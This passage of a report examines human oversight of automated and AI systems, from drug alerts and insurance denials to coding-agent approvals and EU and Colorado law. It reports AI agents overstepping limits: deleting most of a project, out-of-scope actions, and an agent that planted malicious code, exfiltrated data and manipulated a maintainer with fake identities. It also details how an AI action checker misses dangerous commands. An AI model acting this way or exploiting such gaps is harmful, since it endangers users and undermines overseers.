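|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 60% | 68.2% of 496 | 19% |
| Kidney function | 78.2% | 29.4% of 289 | 55% |

The override rate was less than a third higher for kidney alerts than for interaction alerts, but the estimated share of alerts wrongly overridden was nearly three times as high. A doctor who made no mistakes would still have overridden about 41% of the interaction alerts, so a target of zero overrides would have been harmful. These estimates assume the sampled overrides were typical, but the interaction sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and their overrides may have been worse than average.

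The kidney alerts also show that a doctor's override rate can reveal little about the quality of their overrides. Doctors who overrode less often made only slightly better overrides than those who overrode most often. The number of alerts a doctor received may have mattered more. The 7% of prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the rest. These prescribers may have got into the habit of clicking through repeated alerts, or they may have had more patients for whom the drug was justified.

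A police officer who accepts 95% of risk scores and a doctor who overrides 95% of drug alerts may both be deciding without looking at the individual case. Suppose the officer receives 1,000 scores, 100 of them wrong, and accepts a random 95%. The officer corrects 5 wrong scores, misses 95 and changes 45 that were right. If the doctor receives 1,000 alerts, 100 of them important, and overrides a random 95%, the doctor heeds 5 important alerts, misses 95 and changes 45 prescriptions unnecessarily. Both respond correctly in 86% of cases but catch only 5% of the wrong scores or important alerts.

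Dismissing too many alerts and accepting too many scores have different causes, so they need different remedies. Doctors learn to dismiss alerts when most are unimportant, so hospitals should remove the unimportant ones. The US clinics had already screened their interaction alerts, which may help explain why their override rate was much lower than the Saudi hospitals'. Clerks and police officers accept scores when disagreeing takes more time or carries more personal risk than agreeing. They need time to examine cases and protection from blame for reasonable overrides, and any requirement to give reasons should apply to agreeing as well as disagreeing. In either case, the best test is whether people override more often when the machine is wrong, as the Allegheny staff did.

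### Skill after months of working with AI

People can also lose the skill they need to notice the machine's mistakes, as Bainbridge warned. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen, and the doctor decides whether each one is real.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

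| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Their rate still looks higher after the AI was removed, but adjusting for factors such as patients' age and reason for the examination almost eliminates the difference from the first phase. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly in either phase.

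An earlier Polish study, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), found a loss of skill. It examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

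These results can be partly reconciled. For experienced doctors, a loss of two to five points would fit both studies, because the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The Polish study was not randomised, and a different mix of patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall. The Norwegian doctors went through the phases in a fixed order, so the less experienced ones may have improved with practice, which could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

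A hospital could monitor its doctors by having them perform some colonoscopies without AI and tracking how often they find polyps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 30% to 25%, it would need about 1,250 unassisted colonoscopies in each of the two periods compared. That is feasible for assessing a large department but not a single doctor.

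## Records and interviews from software development

Software tools log who approved each change, when, and with what comments, so the logs are detailed evidence of review in ordinary work. People who use coding agents can also decide how many of the agent's actions to approve themselves, and their choices show what they think of the task.

### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. Users are willing to refuse some kinds of request. The higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because a plan is probably much more likely than a single command to differ from what the user wanted.

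Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. A few of these rules allow every command, and far more allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because such a program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

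These choices affect what the 97% measures. People who switch off the checks in effect approve everything, but their approvals don't count towards the rate. Rules also remove prompts for many routine commands, so a higher share of the remaining prompts should be for unusual ones. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in an earlier article. The rise could reflect safer proposals, more habitual clicking or a change in which users still see prompts.

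### The automatic reviewer

In auto mode, now the default on several plans, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. An AI checker, rather than a person, reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Its quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to influence the checker, and instructions that an attacker hides in a web page do not reach the checker directly. The checker's rules block actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass safeguards on shared systems. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of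 work on the code), the checker should block a mass deletion on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Anthropic tested an early version of the checker on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17% of them (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%) and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for it.

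After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. The limit matters because, as with resubmitted drafts, retries give bad work more chances to pass. If each dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 43% in three attempts and 98% in twenty. The limit also brings in a person when the session already shows signs of trouble.

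### What the checker cannot know

Users often leave out limits that seem obvious to them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested three agents on operations tasks with such gaps. One request asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying to delete only the user's own. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) that its agent proposed. Qwen Code's checker approved 80% of its agent's out-of-scope actions, and Codex's approved 93%.

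For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit that the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the checkers' approval rate for out-of-scope actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

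The tasks contained these gaps by design, so the miss rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Still, the results show that a person can contribute knowledge of what they meant. One sentence at the start of a task may convey this better than dozens of prompts during it.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it missed 11% of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's results and prefers to limit which data and tools an agent can reach. In March, he had argued that an AI checker is unpredictable by nature, whereas a sandbox, which restricts an agent's access to files and networks, applies the same rules every time.

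Some engineers already follow Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about the company's customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action on production infrastructure by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, personally checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before sending them. Both reserve manual checks for actions that could do serious damage or affect other people.

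### Why the harm comparison is not causal

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used auto mode. Its safety systems had flagged all the sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. By its grades, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode did serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a production database.

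Users chose which mode to use, so this difference does not show that auto mode prevented harm. Someone working on a production database has good reason to approve each action, so the manual sessions may have included more high-risk work.

The percentages above also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, so they do not show which mode had the higher overall rate of serious harm. If there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, the percentages would mean 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 seriously harmful auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the lower rate among flagged sessions but the higher rate overall.

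The comparison may also be biased against auto mode. According to Vorwerck, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so an auto mode session may contain more actions that could do harm. A better test would assign the modes at random to people doing similar work and count the harm per task. The planted-command experiment is stronger evidence that the checker catches more danger than people do, because both judged the same commands.

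### When agents damage files

Public complaints give some detail about how approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. It classed 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Of the cases where it was possible to tell whether the damage was reversible, 40% involved some permanent loss.

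Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent acted without approval for each action, often because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run a Python set-up script looks routine even to a careful reader, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

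People rarely post about a disaster that an approval prompt prevented, so these reports cannot show how often approval works. They suggest that some users switch off protection because it gets in their way. One person disabled delete protection so an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets the agent work without approval for each change but keeps its changes separate until the user accepts them. The user can therefore reject bad changes without having had to predict what each command would do. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes at the end. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from the user. The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive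 files, because a leaked password cannot be made secret again.

### Do reviewers get used to AI code?

Agents also submit finished work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. A person usually reviews a pull request before merging it into the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub. The 11,429 reviews covered seven months of 2025.

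| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median delay from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The comment figures fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviewers' experience to the last. Changes in the approval rate and the delay are measured from the first half of each person's reviews to the second. About 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

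Yu and colleagues checked whether reviewers had become more lenient overall by looking at human-written pull requests in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of people's. By June, the rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' changes. It was 22.2% in July, but based on only 207 reviews of human code. General leniency would have raised both rates, so something specific to AI code must have changed.

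Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload, in which reviewers stop looking closely after many good experiences. They acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly and that all four main agents received updates during the period.

Better code could explain much of the pattern. Yu and colleagues argue against this because approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, not with the date. But the two effects are hard to separate when the median reviewer did only 17 reviews, and a developer who has used an agent many times may get better code from it by giving it clearer instructions and more suitable tasks. In a related dataset, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had called on the agent.

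The fall in comments is also ambiguous, because reviewers comment mainly when they find something to question, so they comment less on better code. Suppose approvals contain an average of 0.3 comments and other reviews 1.3. The rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience would alone reduce the average number of comments by 14%, even if every reviewer remained equally careful.

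Longer queues are another possibility. The delay includes the time a change waits before anyone opens it, so the jump to 13.5 hours could reflect a backlog, which would give reviewers a reason to hurry. But reviewers may also have given agents' changes low priority, and the link between longer delays and approval was weak and could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues had no record of how long people spent reading.

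The study is good evidence that reviewers became more willing to approve AI code, but not that they missed more faults. To test whether they did, researchers could have other people review a random sample of early and late approvals blind. If the later approvals included a larger share of bad changes, habituation or overload would explain the rise in approvals better than improved code would. Even in the later period, fewer than four reviews in ten ended in approval.

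Agarwal and colleagues found a seemingly opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. Both findings could be true, since a project can review more of its AI code while each reviewer looks less closely. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that some trends reverse under equally reasonable definitions. For example, agents' code gets either more or less independent review than people's code, depending on whether the developer who called on the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

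### A company that doubled its output

The best recent data on review queues come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and the company came close after ten months. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

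| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment. The number of changes with no human review grew even faster. Before the increase, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. If the same baseline applies to both figures, for every 100 pull requests before the increase there were later about 310, of which about 99 had no human review.

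Reviewer overload explains this company's records better than growing trust in AI code does. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled AI-written were as likely as the others to receive a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision, but didn't need more rounds of revision. Reviewers do not seem to have reviewed AI code less strictly than human code, but by the end of the period studied, about 90% of pull requests were AI-written.

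Quality did not obviously fall as a result of the thinner review. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people missed, or the comments that people no longer wrote had seldom prevented serious faults. Some faults also take months to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures do not capture outages or code that becomes harder to maintain, so the company cannot yet know the full effect of the thinner review.

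A manager who watches only the median delay could miss a shortage of people able to review complex changes. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) examines two open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. In the latest period it reports, half of vLLM's merged pull requests took no more than about a day, but the slowest tenth took at least 16.8 days. For SGLang, the figures were about 15 hours and 14.3 days. Complex changes probably account for many of the long delays.

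### How developers say they oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers began their oversight before the agent started work, by setting limits, agreeing on a plan with it and dividing large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched the agent work and relied mostly on reviewing the result.

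They also described shortcuts that made review manageable:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

Each shortcut saves time but leaves a particular kind of fault undetected. Tests reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and sometimes the agent writes the tests too. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although models often make the same mistakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations because nobody can examine everything an agent does. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks.

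Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. How closely people examined an agent's work depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time available and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone may click "approve" only because they are tired. They also recommend letting people reject a whole approach, because an agent that is refused one command may try another with the same effect.

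Setting limits in advance does not always work either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or using automated review. Yang and colleagues got much better results from stated limits, but they took those limits from an answer key, while real users have to think of the right limits themselves.

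### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents gradually makes people worse at judging the agents' work, a problem they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to developers, who get less practice at writing code when they delegate it and know less about the code they review. If they are right, better prompts and shorter queues would help less.

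They also include fatigue in the feedback loop that can arise when companies train agents on approvals. Tired reviewers approve confidently worded plans that are easy to skim, so the agents learn to produce more such plans, which makes careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow and authorise. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these can help, but point out that a tired person may not read them and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. A third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that training on human preferences inherits the raters' weaknesses.

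The argument combines two effects that need different evidence: fatigue within a session, which should fade with rest, and loss of skill, which could last. The evidence for fatigue is stronger, though Anthropic's testers may have approved more commands late in a session for other reasons. The evidence for lasting loss comes mainly from other kinds of work, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether experienced doctors lose skill. Neither Yu and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested whether individual developers became worse at finding faults. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on interviews from a paper by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote, so the two papers don't support the claim independently.

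Their remedies are sensible even if skill loss is small. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do some work without AI. Planted errors could show when a reviewer needs a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. A company could test for lasting skill loss by giving rested developers unfamiliar code with known faults, without AI help, and repeating the test every six months with equally difficult code. It would need a comparison group that still wrote most of its own code to separate the effect of using agents from other changes.

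## Reported failures of review and the legal tests for real review

Few companies open their records to researchers as these software firms did, so most of what the public knows about failed review comes from journalists, lawyers and incident reports. A single case can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is.

### Denying claims in bulk

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna were denying claims in bulk with a program called PxDx, without opening the patients' files. According to company documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

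An average this low is strong evidence on its own that the doctors did not properly read most of the files. If reading a file properly takes at least two minutes, they can have read no more than one in 100, because that alone would have used up all the recorded time.

The average does not show how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna says it uses the technology to check the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, according to The Hospitalist. If a plan does not cover a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a program can detect that from two codes, and a doctor who spent ten minutes on the file might well agree. But the file may contain a reason for an exception that the codes leave out. Only a blind re-review of a random sample of denials could show how often such reasons were missed.

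Cigna's explanation is also more convincing for approvals than for denials. A program that pays straightforward claims automatically should leave doctors more time to review the claims it flags for denial.

Even Cigna's ordinary reviews were quick. A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' organisation PNHP, reported that in early 2022 the company's internal dashboards listed a handling time of four minutes for requests to approve expensive treatment in advance. That was 200 times as long as the bulk denials took. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues complaining that nobody could do a good job in four minutes.

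Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023, alleging that it had failed to give claims a thorough, fair and objective review. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others continue. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna broke the law.

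### Reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

The UK Home Office uses a program called IPIC to recommend what officials should do next in immigration cases. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. According to PPC Land, training materials obtained by the campaign group Privacy International tell officials to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, so accepting takes less work. Privacy International adds that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

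According to a decision by the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office defended IPIC by saying that it follows fixed rules, only makes recommendations and is not an automated decision-making tool. The department also said that officials have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. Without targets, officials have one less reason to approve everything, but they still have to do extra work each time they disagree. Lawyers for affected migrants told Privacy International that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons.

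The training materials are good evidence that officials have an incentive to approve, but they do not show how strongly officials respond to it. Polish job centre clerks also had to give reasons only when they disagreed with a result, and they rarely changed one, but they had other reasons not to. The Home Office could measure the effect by asking a random half of its officials to give reasons for approvals as well as rejections, then comparing the two groups' rejection rates.

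### A code change that people stopped

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to add malicious code to a real, public software project on GitHub, and people stopped it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the agent with its usual safety filters switched off. AISI reports that on 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then discovered that the agent had submitted a malicious pull request to the project.

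The agent also created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, according to the institute's statement, which Pinsent Masons quotes. The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) credits the warning to an outsider, Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. He told the maintainer that the pull request contained a program for installing malware, and the agent used a second account to try to discredit him.

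This case shows that a human veto can withstand deliberate manipulation by an AI. It is weaker evidence for relying on a single reviewer, because the maintainer had help from an outsider who could see the code only because the project was public. Someone reviewing a company's private approval queue would not have that help. The case also doesn't show what share of malicious changes reviewers catch, since one that a maintainer approved might still be undiscovered.

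The institute's own monitoring detected unusual network traffic, and Demir noticed what was in the code. Checks that use different evidence are less likely to miss the same attack, so this combination may be a better model for other organisations than having a second person read the same screen.

### The moral crumple zone

When review fails, the person who approved the proposal is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

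One example in Elish's 2019 paper is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that years of automated flying had left them badly prepared for. They made serious mistakes, but blaming the crash only on "pilot error" leaves out the people who designed a system in which the crew took over only after something had gone wrong.

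A human overseer can deserve part of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company.

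Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight help separate deserved from undeserved blame. The driver had the power to brake and a clear view of the road, but the monotony of the job may have weakened the driver's self-control. A Cigna doctor working through a batch of denials could have opened a file, though perhaps not without falling behind. An official who is allowed to reject a recommendation but cannot see its basis is less to blame than either the driver or the doctor.

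Blame does not always fall on the reviewer. The patients in California sued Cigna, not its doctors. But Elish's idea is still a reason to be suspicious of any log used mainly to identify who clicked "approve".

### The European tests

Whether a reviewer's involvement is real also has legal consequences. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions include explicit consent, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

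An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated. An organisation could defend itself with records of what else its reviewers consulted and of cases where they changed the result. The guidelines set no minimum review time, but 1.2 seconds is too short to weigh a patient's file. The UK inherited the GDPR, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 applies a similar test of "meaningful human involvement". The Home Office's claim that officials make the final decision is therefore not enough to show that their involvement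 is meaningful.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a person's credit score and a lender had refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to.

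The court did not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, but this alone does not prove that loan officers relied on the score. They might have refused the same people after reading their payslips. A randomised test with two equally accurate scores, like the one at the US college, would provide better evidence.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk. It first places a duty on the company that develops the system, which must design it so that reviewers can:

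- understand its limits and notice malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias
- disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system.

The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical feature, at least two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

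The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. To show compliance, developers would document the controls and how they tested them, and organisations using the AI would keep training records and system logs. Those documents could all be in order while the reviewers missed most errors, since even trained reviewers can follow bad advice, as the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan did.

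### Colorado's presumption

European authorities have to ask whether a human reviewer played a real part, whereas Colorado presumes that the AI played one. Colorado's law on automated decisions, which the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates to May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other important matters if an AI system "materially influences" them.

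Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November. If an employer looks at an AI's score, rank or recommendation for a candidate before or while deciding, the state presumes that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided:

- They independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output.
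- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had expertise in the subject.
- They made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the person at the top of the AI's list.

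The earlier August draft was narrower. The law firm Fisher Phillips described it as applying only when the final outcome was consistent with the AI's output. Under the adopted rules, an employer can also use a departure from the output in its defence. That makes sense for an individual case, since a manager who rejects the AI's favourite has not followed its advice. Departures would be poor evidence about a manager's decisions in general, because careless overrides also count as departures.

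The rest of the evidence describes how the manager worked but doesn't show how much the score affected the decision. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people formed their own view first, and many still abandoned it when the AIs disagreed. An employer could measure the score's influence by hiding scores in a random half of cases. If managers advanced 70% of high-scoring candidates when they saw the score and 50% when they did not, the score would have changed the result for about one high-scoring candidate in five, however long the managers spent on their interviews.

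California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January, are narrower and apply only to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A system falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. If the hiring manager in Colorado's example did the work that the employer would have to prove there, California's rules might not apply to the employer.

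### Asking a person to look again

Colorado also gives people a right to challenge an adverse decision through "meaningful human review". According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, the statute requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence, understand the system's purpose, limits and main factors, and not default to its output.

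The attorney general's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), called for a reviewer who, whenever feasible, had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the organisation had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. It also had to record the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and the written reasons for the result. These protections would make it harder to use the reviewer as a moral crumple zone. The draft also barred AI from assisting in the review and set a 45-day deadline. Staney reports that the adopted rules kept both provisions.

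Two examples in the draft show how much depends on what the reviewer examines. In one, a landlord's system advises against renewing a tenant's lease because it counts rental violations of which the tenant was later cleared. Running the system again would repeat the mistake, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. In the other, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms only that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, so repeated reviews of this kind could leave a badly chosen threshold in place.

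The Colorado Department of Law also proposed treating a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that review had been meaningful. A reversal shows that the reviewer had the power to change the result, but not that the review was careful, because a careless reviewer can reverse a correct decision. Careful review may also produce no reversals if every decision in a batch was right.

The draft gave people a right to a review only as far as it was "commercially reasonable". It listed factors such as the harm, whether it could be undone, the cost, and the availability of qualified reviewers, and required the organisation to prove that a review would be unreasonable. It presumed that a review was reasonable if someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce reviewing time, although an organisation that employs too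 few reviewers could use the shortage to justify doing fewer reviews.

Business groups wanted a less demanding version. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption went beyond the statute and that the state had not published a cost estimate. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months to prepare. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and that promise does not bind future enforcement.

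Companies may get extra time. Staney notes that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December, and that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

### What would satisfy each test

The table compares the tests. The last column gives the records most likely to help an organisation show that its review was real.

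| Test | Authority | Time | Information | Competence | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Can change the decision | None stated | All relevant data | Competent to change the decision | Other data consulted, results changed |
| EU AI Act | Can disregard, reverse or stop | None stated | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Necessary competence and training | Design documents, training records, logs |
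| California | Can make or change the decision | None stated | The output and other relevant information | Can interpret the output | The reviewer's own analysis |
| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | Can conduct their own review | "Reasonably necessary" | Substantial information besides the output | Subject expertise | Proof of the review, or a decision against the output |
| Colorado, review on request | Can approve, modify or override | Reply within 45 days | Primary evidence and the system's main factors | Trained | Times, evidence and written reasons |

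Only Colorado's presumption explicitly considers the reviewer's time, although lack of time was the Cigna doctors' most obvious problem. None of the legal tests requires an organisation to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could refuse any command but still approved most of the dangerous ones. A regulator could ask for results from seeded test cases and blind re-review alongside the paperwork.

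### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when organisations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

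Green argues from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and they often override it in the wrong cases. The policies therefore offer little protection, but the reassurance they provide lets an agency introduce a flawed or controversial system and answer every objection by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. If the system then does harm, the agency can blame that person.

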